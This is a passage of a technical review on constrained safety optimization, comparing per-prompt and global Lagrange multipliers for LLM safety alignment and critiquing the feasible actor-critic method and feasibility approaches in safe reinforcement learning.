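Even when B has its own multiplier, half of the responses to it are harmful, because refusals, which score −1, offset answers, which score +1. This is safety compensation within a prompt. Lowering the limit to −0.9 for both prompts would reduce harmful answers to B to 5%, but it would also reduce harmless answers to A to 20%. Changing the cost works better here. If the cost is the positive part of the score and the limit is 0.05, both of A's responses have zero cost, and the policy still answers A 88% of the time. B's multiplier rises to about 4.9,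 and the policy answers B 5% of the time.

### Solving the dual before training

Evaluating the dual function requires responses only from the reference model, so an algorithm can in principle find the multipliers before any training. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) do this for a global multiplier. They sample responses from the reference model, score them for helpfulness and safety, minimize the averaged dual function, and then train the language model once on the reward adjusted by the resulting multiplier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) derives the same closed-form policy but observes that practical algorithms typically alternate between approximate updates of the policy and the multipliers.

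Huang and colleagues tested their method on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, with 1,000 prompts and 128 responses to each. They trained eight models, each required to be safer than the reference model by a different average amount. The safety gains, as scored by the safety model used in the optimization, were close to the dual function's predictions. This is good evidence that the closed form describes real training reasonably well when there is one multiplier.

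The same 128,000 scored responses could also be used to find a separate multiplier for each of the 1,000 prompts, with one binary search per prompt, though Huang and colleagues didn't try this. The main difficulty would be noise. They found that the global multiplier settled with about 600 prompts, but came out too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially under strict safety requirements. Consistent with this, Chittepu and colleagues prove an error bound for the global multiplier in which one term shrinks as the number of prompts grows, but another shrinks only with the number of responses per prompt, $K$, in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$.

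A separate multiplier depends only on the responses to one prompt. Suppose the reference model gives a safe response to some prompt 5% of the time. With 16 samples, there is a 44% chance that none is safe, in which case the search would wrongly find that no policy can meet the limit. With 128 samples, that chance falls to about 0.1%.

Errors in the cost model also matter more for separate multipliers. If the model scores all responses to some prompts too low and all responses to others too high, the errors may cancel in the overall average, but each one shifts a per-prompt limit. If it scored both responses to B 0.5 too low, B's multiplier would fall from 1 to 0.45 and the policy would answer B 75% of the time. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring an improvement over the reference model, since adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves the improvement unchanged.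 A per-prompt version could require $c_\pi(x)\le c_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(x)-b$ for some margin $b$. But on a prompt where the reference model is very harmful, a modest improvement would be enough to pass.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) already solves for separate multipliers, but it does so while the model generates text, without training it. At each step, the method treats the prompt and the partial response as a state, with minimum levels for qualities such as harmlessness. Solving the dual exactly at every token would take too long, so the method replaces the dual function with a quadratic approximation around zero, whose minimum has a formula. This approximation can be very inaccurate. For prompt B, a quadratic fitted to $\phi_x$ at zero gives a multiplier of 1.8 instead of 1, so only 16% of responses to B would be answers.

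On a set of safety prompts, GPT-4 judged how often each method's responses were at least as helpful as comparison responses. This method's rate exceeded that of the best earlier multi-objective decoding method by 22.3%, and it met the harmlessness threshold. The earlier method uses a weighted sum with no thresholds, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from having a multiplier per state and how much from having a threshold at all.

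### Shared weights tie the prompts together again

The problem can be solved separately for each prompt only if the policy can change its responses to one prompt without affecting the others. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on prompt B also changes its behavior on prompt A. Huang and colleagues state a corresponding condition: their method approximates the optimal policy if there is enough training data and some choice of the model's weights can represent any given policy.

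In the extreme case, the model can't distinguish A from B and answers both with the same probability. B's limit caps this probability at 50%, so the probability of answering A falls from 88% to 50%. A's multiplier remains 0 because its limit still has slack, but B's rises from 1 to 2 because the penalty on B must now offset the reward for answering both prompts. If B makes up a share $q$ of the data, its multiplier is $1/q$, or 10 when B makes up a tenth.

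Real models fall somewhere between this case and complete freedom. The optimal multiplier for a hazardous prompt depends partly on how often that prompt appears and on which benign prompts the model treats similarly. Sampling hazardous prompts more often can change the trained policy as well as the speed of learning. Multipliers solved separately for each prompt in advance are therefore best used as starting values. The weights also make the problem non-convex, which can leave a gap between the dual optimum and the best policy the network can represent.

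### Whether separate limits can increase the reward

Ma and colleagues claim in their Theorem 9 that limits on individual states lead to at least as much reward as a limit on the average. But their Theorem 8 shows that, if every initial state is feasible, the statewise limit implies the average one, just as the per-prompt limit does. The policies that meet the statewise limit are therefore a subset of those that meet the average limit, and the best policy in a subset can't have a higher reward than the best policy in the full set. Both theorems can hold only if the highest rewards under the two limits are equal. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for testing safe-driving methods, cites Ma and colleagues for the view that the statewise problem is a stricter version of the average one, which agrees with Theorem 8.

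The dual functions lead to the same conclusion. A global multiplier minimizes the average of $\phi_x$ with one value for all prompts, while separate multipliers minimize each $\phi_x$ individually, so

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\phi_x(\lambda)\Big]\;\le\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\mathbb{E}_x\big[\phi_x(\lambda)\big].$$

When strong duality holds, the left side is the best objective under per-prompt limits and the right side is the best under the average limit. In the two-prompt example, these values are 1.22 and 1.41. Separate multipliers can lower the best attainable reward but never raise it, because slack in one state can no longer offset a violation in another. Ma and colleagues argue that separate multipliers add flexibility and so lead to better policies, but the flexibility is in the penalties.

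The two-prompt example doesn't meet the assumptions of Theorem 9, which requires the initial states to form a convex set, so that any mixture of two states is also a state. The reward must also be concave in the state and the policy, and the cost convex in them. But a problem that meets these conditions can still contradict the theorem. Let the starting state $s$ be uniform between 0 and 1, let a policy be a single action $a$ between 0 and 1 used in every state, and let the reward be $a$, the cost $a+s$ and the limit 1.5. The reward and cost are linear, and $a=0$ keeps the cost strictly below the limit in every state. The average limit allows $a=1$, for a reward of 1. The statewise limit must also hold at $s=1$, so $a$ can be at most 0.5, for a reward of 0.5.

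The proof uses a false lemma, that minimizing a jointly convex function of two variables over one of them leaves a concave function of the other. The result is actually convex. For example, minimizing $x^2+y^2$ over $y$ leaves $x^2$. The proof then applies Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a function to its value at the average, in the wrong direction. For the problem above, the proof requires the best reward in each state, averaged over states, to be at least the best reward at the average state, but the first is 0.875 and the second is 1.

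The proof also assumes that the policy can take any action in any state, an assumption missing from the theorem's statement. Allowing this in the same problem raises the statewise reward only to 0.875. The assumption also conflicts with the requirement that the reward be concave in the state, because such a policy can take a poor action in one state and good actions in the states on either side. Even if the theorem were correct, it would be of little use for language models, since there is no obvious sense in which a prompt can lie halfway between two others.

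Separate limits can lead to more reward in one case, when no policy can meet the limit for some initial states. Theorem 8 rules this case out by requiring all initial states to be feasible. The statewise problem drops the limit for infeasible states, while the average limit still counts their cost. If a third prompt is added that is as common as A and B, and every response to it costs +1, the average limit forces the policy to compensate by answering A only 78% of the time and B only 30%. The policy still answers A 88% of the time and B 50% under per-prompt limits that exempt the third prompt.

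The robot experiments don't support the theorem either. In three walking tasks with a speed limit, the method of Ma and colleagues had the highest average reward of the four methods tested. In two navigation tasks with obstacles, it had the lowest. It scored 17.1 in one, where the other methods scored 18.8 to 25.7, and 7.5 in the other, where they scored 11.0 to 18.6. It also uses a different learning algorithm from the three baselines, which could account for its advantage in walking. Ma and colleagues describe the lower reward in the navigation tasks as a reasonable sacrifice for safety, which one would expect from Theorem 8.

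## Training a multiplier network with the feasible actor-critic

Ma and colleagues (2021) train their multiplier network together with the policy, in an algorithm they call the feasible actor-critic (FAC). Several later robotics papers on statewise safety build on FAC or use it as a baseline. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues had already trained a network to output a multiplier for each state. Their constraint was a minimum reward, so a robot had to keep doing its task well at every moment while using as little force as possible. Ma and colleagues, who don't cite this work, applied state-dependent multipliers to safety costs.

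### The training loop

FAC adds a cost limit to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for robot control. In an actor-critic method, the policy (the actor) learns from critics, networks that predict how much reward or cost will follow if the robot takes a given action in a given state and then follows its current policy. SAC also rewards the policy for acting somewhat randomly, so that it keeps exploring.

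FAC trains five networks: two critics for reward, one critic for cost, the policy and the multiplier network. Each has two hidden layers of 256 units. The training loop repeats these steps:

1. The robot acts, and the algorithm stores the state, action, reward, cost and next state in a replay buffer, which holds the last 500,000 steps.
2. The algorithm draws 256 stored steps at random and updates the three critics.
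3. On every second round of critic updates, it also updates the policy and the strength of the randomness bonus. In the harder navigation tasks, it does so on every fourth round.
4. On every sixth round (every twelfth in navigation), it updates the multiplier network.

### What each network learns

Each reward critic $Q_i(s,a)$ learns to match a target built from the observed reward and the critics' own predictions for the next state:

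$$y=r+\gamma\Big(\min_{i\in\{1,2\}}\bar Q_i(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\Big),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s').$$

The loss is the squared difference between $Q_i(s,a)$ and $y$. The bars denote slowly updated copies of the critics, which keep the target stable, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the randomness bonus. The method uses two critics because the policy is trained to favor actions with high predicted reward, and some of those predictions are too high. Using the smaller of the two predictions reduces this overestimation. Ma and colleagues take this loss from SAC unchanged.

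The cost critic $Q_C(s,a)$ learns in the same way, but without the randomness bonus:

$$J(\phi_C)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\Big(Q_C(s,a)-\big(c+\gamma_C\,\bar Q_C(s',a')\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

(The gradient formula that Ma and colleagues print evaluates $\bar Q_C$ at the current state and action, which appears to be a misprint, since their loss uses the next ones.)

For a cost critic, underestimation is the dangerous error because it moves the policy toward actions that only look safe. FAC has a single cost critic, so it lacks the protection that SAC's two critics give to rewards. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), a related algorithm, SAC with one global multiplier, predicted costs of about −800 when the true values had to lie between 0 and 100, and the reward collapsed. Preventing the critic from predicting negative costs fixed the problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier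 Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* trains two cost critics and uses the larger prediction. An implementer could do both with little extra work, as long as costs are never negative.

The policy minimizes

$$J_\pi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal B,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-Q(s,a)+\lambda_\xi(s)\big(Q_C(s,a)-d\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal B$ is the replay buffer and $\xi$ stands for the weights of the multiplier network. This is the statewise Lagrangian with its sign reversed and with critics in place of the true expected reward and cost. During the policy update, $\lambda_\xi(s)$ is just a number that sets the price of cost in that state. The threshold $d$ has no effect on the update, because it doesn't depend on the policy. A separate rule adjusts $\alpha$ to keep the policy's randomness near a target level.

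### The multiplier gradient

The multiplier network ascends the part of this loss that depends on it. For a single state and a sampled action, its gradient is

$$\big(Q_C(s,a)-d\big)\,\nabla_\xi\lambda_\xi(s).$$

The factor $Q_C-d$ is the predicted violation, and $\nabla_\xi\lambda_\xi(s)$ is the direction to move the weights to raise the multiplier at $s$. If the limit is 10, a predicted cost of 13 gives a factor of 3, which raises the multiplier, and a predicted cost of 4 gives a factor of −6, which lowers it. If the multipliers were entries in a table, this update would be ordinary dual ascent on each entry.

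In a network, a step that raises the multiplier in one state also changes it in others. Bohez and colleagues rely on this, assuming that nearby states need similar multipliers. Without some such assumption, the network could not produce useful multipliers for states it had never seen. But sharing updates across states also makes safety compensation possible again. Suppose the network cannot distinguish the two states above, so they share a multiplier. If they are equally common, their average violation is −1.5, and the shared multiplier falls even though one state is over its limit. If the network ignores its input entirely, FAC has a single global multiplier. How far FAC enforces separate limits therefore depends on how well its multiplier network distinguishes hazardous states from harmless ones.

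### Keeping the multiplier non-negative

A negative multiplier would reward the policy for incurring cost. Ma and colleagues list a linear output layer for their networks, which by itself could produce negative values, and they don't explain how they prevent this. *SafeRL-Kit* reimplements FAC and applies the softplus function to the network's raw output $z$, so $\lambda=\log(1+e^z)$ is always positive.

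Softplus slows learning when the multiplier is small, because its slope, $1-e^{-\lambda}$, is then close to 0. The slope scales the update twice, once in the gradient and once when the change in $z$ becomes a change in $\lambda$. For the same violation and step size, a multiplier of 2 therefore moves about 80 times as fast as a multiplier of 0.1. If a state with a multiplier near zero becomes hazardous, its penalty can stay small for a long time, unless updates to neighboring states happen to raise its multiplier.

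Clipping negative outputs to zero is worse in this respect, because a clipped output has zero gradient, so training on that state can't raise its multiplier. Bohez and colleagues have the network output the logarithm of the multiplier, restricted to a fixed range. This also slows changes near zero, but they start the multiplier at the top of the range, where the constraint has the most weight. That suits their problem, because an untrained robot can't yet do its task and so falls short of the minimum reward.

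### Delaying and slowing the multiplier

FAC starts training the multiplier network only when the predicted cost gets close to the threshold. Ma and colleagues present this as an alternative to more elaborate ways of controlling oscillation, but they don't specify how close the cost must be. The delay might help because a new cost critic predicts values near zero for every state, so with a limit of 10 the estimated violation is about −10 everywhere. Training on these predictions would drive all the multipliers toward zero before the critic had learned anything, and with softplus they would recover slowly.

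The update intervals are also meant to improve stability. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, whose algorithm has the same structure, gives conditions under which training converges to a locally optimal policy when there are finitely many states and actions. The critics must learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, with the gaps between the three speeds widening during training. This order makes sense because the policy and the multiplier both depend on the critics, and the multiplier should respond to violations that remain after the policy has had time to adjust.

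| Setting | Ma and colleagues | *SafeRL-Kit* |
|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | 0.00003, falling to 0.000001 | 0.0003 |
| Multiplier learning rate | 0.00005, falling to 0.000005 | 0.00001 |
| Policy updated every | 2 or 4 steps | 2 steps |
| Multiplier updated every | 6 or 12 steps | 12 steps |
| Multiplier speed relative to policy | 0.56, rising to 1.7 | 0.006 |

The last row gives the ratio of the two learning rates, each multiplied by how often its network is updated. It is only a rough guide, because equal learning rates don't produce equal changes in two different networks. The settings of Ma and colleagues seem to go against the ordering. Their multiplier is updated a third as often as their policy but has a higher learning rate, and by the end of training it is nominally the faster of the two. In *SafeRL-Kit*, the multiplier is 180 times slower than the policy. This slower setting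 is probably the better starting point for reimplementing FAC.

### Visited states in place of starting states

The derivation of the statewise Lagrangian averages over starting states, but FAC draws its states from the replay buffer, as does *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Episodes in the navigation tasks last up to 1,000 steps, so only about one in a thousand states in the buffer is a starting state.

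This changes the constraint. A limit on starting states caps the discounted cost of the whole episode from its first step, while a limit on visited states caps the remaining discounted cost from every step. Suppose a robot is safe for 200 steps and then takes 20 dangerous steps, each with a cost of 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. The cost from the starting state is about 2.4, well under a limit of 10. The cost from the state just before the danger is about 18, so the policy violates the limit there. The limit on visited states is probably better for a robot, because danger still matters when it comes late in an episode.

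One complication is that the set of constraints shifts during training, because the buffer changes as the policy changes, whereas the distribution of starting states is fixed. Another is that the buffer keeps states that only an earlier, worse policy would have reached. From some of these states, the robot can't satisfy the constraint whatever it does. The multiplier keeps growing there, which Ma and colleagues use as a sign of infeasibility.

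If a language model's whole response counts as one action, the prompt is the only state in an episode, so the two versions differ only in how often each prompt appears. If every token is an action, training on visited states would put a limit on every partial response.

### Walking robots with a speed limit

Ma and colleagues first tested FAC on three walking robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each robot earned reward for walking but had a speed limit of 1.5. The three baselines limit the average cost. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) directly computes policy updates that should respect the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian add a global multiplier to the standard algorithms trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and PPO. The table gives the mean return (total reward), its standard deviation, and the mean speed at the end of training over five random seeds.

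| Robot | FAC | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, return | 1318 ± 26 | 1303 ± 120 | 967 ± 56 | 1180 ± 432 |
| HalfCheetah, speed | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.43 | 1.63 |
| Walker2d, return | 1651 ± 314 | 979 ± 400 | 1483 ± 384 | 460 ± 69 |
| Walker2d, speed | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| Ant, return | 2121 ± 68 | 1898 ± 111 | 2017 ± 119 | 1646 ± 117 |
| Ant, speed | 1.48 | 1.44 | 1.52 | 1.43 |

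FAC and CPO both kept the mean speed under the limit on all three robots, while TRPO-Lagrangian failed to on two of them. FAC's lead in return is sometimes small. On HalfCheetah, it beat CPO by 15 points, but CPO's results varied by 120 between seeds.

These tasks don't really test statewise safety, because the reported measure is an average speed. A robot that alternates between walking too fast and too slowly could pass. The results do show that a multiplier network can be trained without losing reward, at least where the constraint is easy.

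### Navigation around obstacles

The other two tasks, Point-Button and Car-Goal, come from Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation problems. In both, a robot collects bonuses in an arena while avoiding obstacles, some of which move. The cost is 1 for each dangerous step and 0 otherwise, and at most 10% of steps may be dangerous. If dangerous steps are spread evenly, a 10% rate gives a discounted cost of $0.1/(1-0.99)=10$, which Ma and colleagues use as the limit $d$.

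They then ran 100 test episodes with each method's final policy and counted an episode as dangerous if more than 10% of its steps were dangerous. The returns and the shares of dangerous steps are again means over five seeds.

| Task and measure | FAC | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button, return | 17.1 | 25.7 | 18.8 | 20.5 |
| Point-Button, dangerous steps | 6.4% | 13.2% | 10.5% | 11.1% |
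| Point-Button, dangerous episodes in 100 | 3 | 73 | 52 | 66 |
| Car-Goal, return | 7.5 | 18.6 | 12.5 | 11.0 |
| Car-Goal, dangerous steps | 6.1% | 16.7% | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Car-Goal, dangerous episodes in 100 | 8 | 77 | 69 | 47 |

The difference in dangerous episodes is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of test episodes. It is also consistent with a limit on average cost, which allows individual episodes to exceed it. The clearest case is PPO-Lagrangian in Car-Goal, which met the limit on average but exceeded it in almost half of its episodes. Ma and colleagues also plotted the predicted cost of a batch of states in Point-Button during training. Most states were below the limit with FAC, while the distribution for TRPO-Lagrangian was centered on the limit, with about half the states above it.

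But FAC also had a much lower average cost than the baselines. Ma and colleagues say that TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian satisfied the average constraint, yet three of the four results in the table are above 10%. A method that averages 6% will usually have fewer episodes above 10% than one that averages 11%, whatever kind of multiplier it uses.

In Point-Button, FAC's lower average share of dangerous steps could account for most of the drop in episodes above the limit, from 66 in 100 with PPO-Lagrangian to 3 in 100 with FAC. If that share varies between episodes along a bell curve, PPO-Lagrangian's mean of 11.1% and its 66 episodes above the limit imply a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. With the same curve centered on FAC's mean, about 8 episodes in 100 would be above the limit. The estimate is crude, because the means and the episode counts come from different runs,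 and the bell curve is an assumption.

A low average cost is partly an intended result of statewise limits. A more useful comparison would be between FAC and a global multiplier whose limit was tightened until their average costs matched. That would show which method had fewer dangerous episodes and more reward, but Ma and colleagues didn't run it. FAC's return in Car-Goal was about a third lower than PPO-Lagrangian's, so a stricter baseline could have lost some return and still compared well.

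### Differences between the learning algorithms

FAC is built on SAC, an off-policy algorithm that can learn from steps recorded under earlier versions of the policy and reuses each step many times. CPO, TRPO and PPO are on-policy, so they learn from recent steps and then discard them. Off-policy methods usually need far less experience to reach the same performance. *SafeRL-Kit* trained its off-policy methods for 500,000 to 1 million steps and notes that an earlier on-policy benchmark used 10 million even for simple tasks.

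The two families also estimate cost differently. FAC has a critic that predicts the future cost of each action, and the policy can follow the critic's gradient directly toward safer actions. On-policy methods estimate from sampled trajectories whether an action was better or worse than average, which is noisier. Any of these differences could improve safety or reward even without the multiplier network, so Ma and colleagues' experiments can't show how much of the gain came from the separate multipliers.

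### A comparison on the same algorithm

*SafeRL-Kit* comes closer to isolating the effect of the multipliers. It implements FAC and a global-multiplier method with the same critics, network sizes and learning rates, and on the same off-policy algorithm, TD3, which resembles SAC but has no randomness bonus. It aims for almost complete avoidance of danger, with a cost limit of 0.1, compared with 10 in the Safety Gym tests of Ma and colleagues. With a cost of 1 per dangerous step and a discount factor of 0.99, a single dangerous step that is certain to happen within about the next 230 steps exceeds that limit.

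FAC reduced dangerous steps in only one of the two tasks. In the first, a simulated race car had to stay under a speed limit, and the number of dangerous steps per episode was about the same with the global multiplier (7.3) and with FAC (7.8). In the second, a car had to drive through dense traffic. FAC cut dangerous steps per episode from 9.2 to 3.3, but the share of successful drives fell from 74% to 68%.

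*Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, a follow-up from largely the same group (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues), extends the comparison to six tasks with five seeds each. The cost rate is the percentage of dangerous steps in test episodes after training, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Return, global multiplier | Return, FAC | Cost rate, global multiplier | Cost rate, FAC |
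|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking under a speed limit | 897 | 979 | 27.17 ± 14.00 | 1.07 ± 0.58 |
| Balancing a pole | 232 | 214 | 0.03 ± 0.06 | 0.02 ± 0.03 |
| Flying along a path | 241 | 218 | 5.77 ± 2.27 | 6.33 ± 3.55 |
| Safety Gym navigation | 12.3 | 9.7 | 2.47 ± 0.41 | 1.84 ± 0.88 |
| Pushing an object with an arm | 0.77 | 0.92 | 6.28 ± 4.44 | 3.48 ± 2.55 |
| Driving in traffic | 0.74 | 0.69 | 1.85 ± 0.98 | 0.66 ± 0.10 |

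FAC has a lower cost rate on five of the six tasks and a lower return on four. The confidence intervals for cost are clearly separate on only two tasks, walking and driving. In Safety Gym navigation, the setting closest to the original tests, FAC reduced the cost rate by about a quarter and the return by about a fifth. This cost reduction is much smaller than the difference between 3 and 52 dangerous episodes in the original tests. The two results use different limits and measures, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the underlying algorithm and the lower average cost account for much of the original advantage.

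The driving results appear to be the earlier *SafeRL-Kit* runs reported again, not a replication. Dividing the earlier costs per episode by 500 gives the new cost rates, to within rounding, for all four methods that appear in both papers. In the arm-pushing task, the global multiplier's cost rate, 6.28 ± 4.44, is identical to that of an unrelated method, so one of the two may be a copying error.

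FAC's advantage is more consistent during training. It had a lower overall rate of dangerous steps than the global multiplier on all six tasks, and the difference was clear on four. In the walking task, 1.85% of training steps were dangerous with FAC and 8.01% with the global multiplier. Part of the advantage may come from the starting values. *SafeRL-Kit* starts the global multiplier at 0, while a softplus network whose raw outputs begin near zero starts every state's multiplier at about 0.69, so FAC would penalize cost from the first update. If Zhang and colleagues kept these settings, a fairer test would start both at the same value.

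### Oscillation and sensitivity

Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that FAC suffers from "oscillations and sensitivity to the update of the multiplier network", and they leave both problems to future work. *SafeRL-Kit* varied the multiplier's learning rate and found that higher rates sometimes made performance dramatically worse, and that FAC was more sensitive to the rate than the method with a global multiplier. Both toolkit papers recommend a multiplier learning rate far below the policy's. A 2026 rerun of FAC on a shared SAC backbone also found pronounced oscillations.

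## Handling states and prompts where no policy meets the limit

A multiplier that keeps rising may mean that training hasn't yet found a safe policy, or that no safe policy exists. Ma and colleagues illustrate the second case with a car braking for a fixed obstacle.

### Feasible and infeasible states

The car can brake at up to 5 m/s². From speed $v$ it needs a distance of $v^2/(2\times5)$ to stop, which is 10 m at 10 m/s and 40 m at 20 m/s. If the car is moving at 10 m/s and the obstacle is 8 m ahead, it will crash under any policy, so the state is infeasible. (One of their captions prints the inequality the wrong way round, but their appendix has it right.)

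In general, let $v_C^\pi(s)$ be the expected discounted cost from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The infeasible region is

$$\mathcal S_I=\{s : v_C^\pi(s)>d \ \text{for every policy } \pi\},$$

and the feasible region is everything else. Each policy also has its own feasible region, made up of the states from which that policy meets the limit. A badly trained policy may fail in many states where a better one would succeed. Ma and colleagues trained a braking policy under an average limit, starting only from feasible states, and tested it from a grid of 10,000 starting states. The region from which it stopped in time matched the true feasible region poorly.

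*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives imperfect training and a badly designed constraint as two reasons why a controller ends up unable to satisfy its constraint. In the paper's braking task, both kinds of failure began from feasible states. A policy trained for 50 steps left the safe set, while one trained for 10,000 steps stayed inside it. A planner that looked only a few steps ahead also failed, because it didn't brake until it was too late to stop.

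### Why the multiplier diverges

In an infeasible state, the dual ascent step $\alpha(v_C^\pi(s)-d)$ is positive for every policy, so Ma and colleagues conclude that the multiplier goes to infinity. If every policy exceeds the limit by at least $g$, $n$ updates with a fixed step size $\alpha$ raise the multiplier by at least $\alpha g n$. A real run has a finite number of updates, so the multiplier becomes large but stays finite.

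In a state where no policy meets the limit, reward matters less and less as the multiplier grows, and the policy comes close to minimizing cost alone, which is the best it can do there. But the state shares its batch with others. If one state in a batch of 256 has a multiplier of 1,000 and the rest have multipliers of 1, that state carries about 80% of the total penalty weight. Ma and colleagues warn that continuing to optimize infeasible states damages performance.

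Infeasible states also undermine convergence proofs. The proof in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* measures progress by the distance to an optimal multiplier function, which doesn't exist if the robot can start in an infeasible state.

### Reading feasibility from the multiplier

Ma and colleagues use the trained multiplier network to tell which states are infeasible:

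| Multiplier | Their interpretation |
|---|---|
| Zero | The limit has slack, so the state is inside the feasible region |
| Positive and finite | The limit is active, so the state is on the boundary of the feasible region |
| Very large | The state is infeasible |

In the navigation tasks, any multiplier above 2 counts as very large. At the optimum, the reward gradient and the cost gradient weighted by the multiplier cancel, so the multiplier should roughly equal the size of the reward gradient divided by the size of the unweighted cost gradient. The cut-off of 2 is the average of this ratio.

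An average ratio describes a typical multiplier, but a feasible state can need a larger one. The earlier hazardous prompt, with a rectified cost and a limit of 0.05, was feasible but needed a multiplier of about 4.9. The cut-off also depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every optimal multiplier by 10.

The evidence for this interpretation is one episode from each of two navigation tasks. In Point-Button, the multiplier was above 2 while moving blocks obstructed the robot. The robot turned and waited, the multiplier fell once the blocks had moved away, and it reached zero as the robot neared its goal. This behavior is plausible, but Ma and colleagues report no error rate. By their definition, the obstructed state may have been feasible. With a limit of 10 and a cost of 1 per dangerous step, a state is infeasible only if every policy incurs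 a discounted cost above 10, which takes at least 11 dangerous steps. If the robot could wait for the blocks to pass with fewer than 11 dangerous steps, some policy met the limit.

Ma and colleagues argue that the cost critic alone can't identify infeasible states, because a high predicted cost may come from an infeasible state or from a poor policy. That is true, but the multiplier only partly solves the problem. It is a running total of past violations, so it combines their size and duration. With a step size of 0.01 and a violation of 1 at each update, it rises from 0 to 2 in 200 updates, whether or not the state is feasible.

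A feasible state can have a large multiplier just because the policy is learning slowly. Its multiplier also rises indefinitely if the critic overestimates cost by more than the slack that the best policy could achieve.

Noise biases the multiplier upward because clipping stops negative errors from pushing it below zero, while positive errors still raise it. Suppose a prompt's true average cost is 0.1 below the limit, single-response scores have a standard deviation of 3, and the step size is 0.1. If the policy didn't react, the multiplier would average about 4.5, although it should be zero.

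Sharing a multiplier network across states causes further errors. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, the network can over-penalize safe states near hazards. It can also lose the penalty on a state that is still hazardous once the policy starts visiting other states, so a small multiplier doesn't prove that a state is feasible either.

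### Feasibility functions

Other methods estimate feasibility directly. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy's feasibility function as one that is zero or negative exactly in the states from which the policy never violates the constraint. An algorithm must also be able to compute this function by repeated updates, much as it computes expected reward. This standard allows no future violations, whereas Ma and colleagues allowed a discounted cost of 10.

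The table compares three such functions. In the unsafe example, the first violation comes after 20 steps, lasts 5 steps and reaches a size of 3. In the safe example, the robot always keeps a margin of at least 2. The discount factor is 0.99.

| Function | What it measures | Unsafe example | Safe example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost value | Discounted number of violations | 4.0 | 0 |
| Constraint decay | $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation | 0.82 | 0 |
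| Reachability value | Largest violation at any step, or minus the smallest margin | 3 | −2 |

The first two functions are exactly zero in every safe state, so a small error in a learned estimate can make a safe state look infeasible. The reachability value is negative wherever the policy keeps a margin, so it can tolerate some error there.

### Choosing a constraint that every state can meet

The safe set actor-critic, introduced in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, keeps a multiplier for each state but changes the constraint. An ordinary cost signal arrives only after a dangerous action, so a policy has to keep experiencing danger in order to keep learning about it. The new method instead uses a safety index that rises as danger approaches:

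$$\phi(s)=\sigma+d_{\min}^{\,n}-\ell^{\,n}-k\,\dot \ell .$$

Here $\ell$ is the distance to the obstacle, $\dot\ell$ is how fast it changes, $d_{\min}$ is the minimum safe distance, and $\sigma$, $n$ and $k$ are positive parameters. Take $\sigma=0.1$, $n=k=1$ and $d_{\min}=1$. A robot 2 m from an obstacle has an index of −0.9 if it is standing still and 2.1 if it is approaching at 3 m/s. The constraint on each action is

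$$\phi(s')<\max\{\phi(s)-\eta,\,0\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\eta$ is a small positive number. A robot whose index is already positive doesn't have to be safe immediately. It only has to reduce the index by more than $\eta$ or bring it below zero, for example by braking.

The method assumes that every starting state has at least one action that satisfies this constraint, and it sets the parameters of the index to make this true. The trained policies had no violations in any test environment, including Safety Gym and a driving task run on a real vehicle controller. But someone has to design a suitable index, which is fairly easy for distances and speeds and much harder for harmful text. If the assumption fails in some state, the multiplier there still diverges.

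### Different updates inside and outside the feasible region

Feasible policy iteration doesn't use a multiplier. It repeats three steps:

1. Compute how much reward the current policy earns from each state.
2. Compute the policy's feasibility function, which gives its feasible region.
3. Update the policy. Outside the region, choose the action that minimizes the feasibility function. Inside it, choose the action that maximizes reward among those that keep the system in the region.

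The current policy defines the region, so the algorithm doesn't need to know in advance which states are infeasible. As the policy improves, more states enter the region, and the algorithm starts to optimize reward in them. Infeasible states never enter, so the policy keeps minimizing danger there. An infinite multiplier would have the same effect in those states, but here no multiplier grows and distorts the rest of the batch.

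Yang and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions and deterministic transitions, the feasible region never shrinks. They also prove that the feasibility function's distance from its optimum falls at least as fast as $\gamma^k$ after $k$ iterations. The neural-network version is only an approximation. It treats a state as feasible if the constraint decay function is below 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, this means the first violation is at least 230 steps away.

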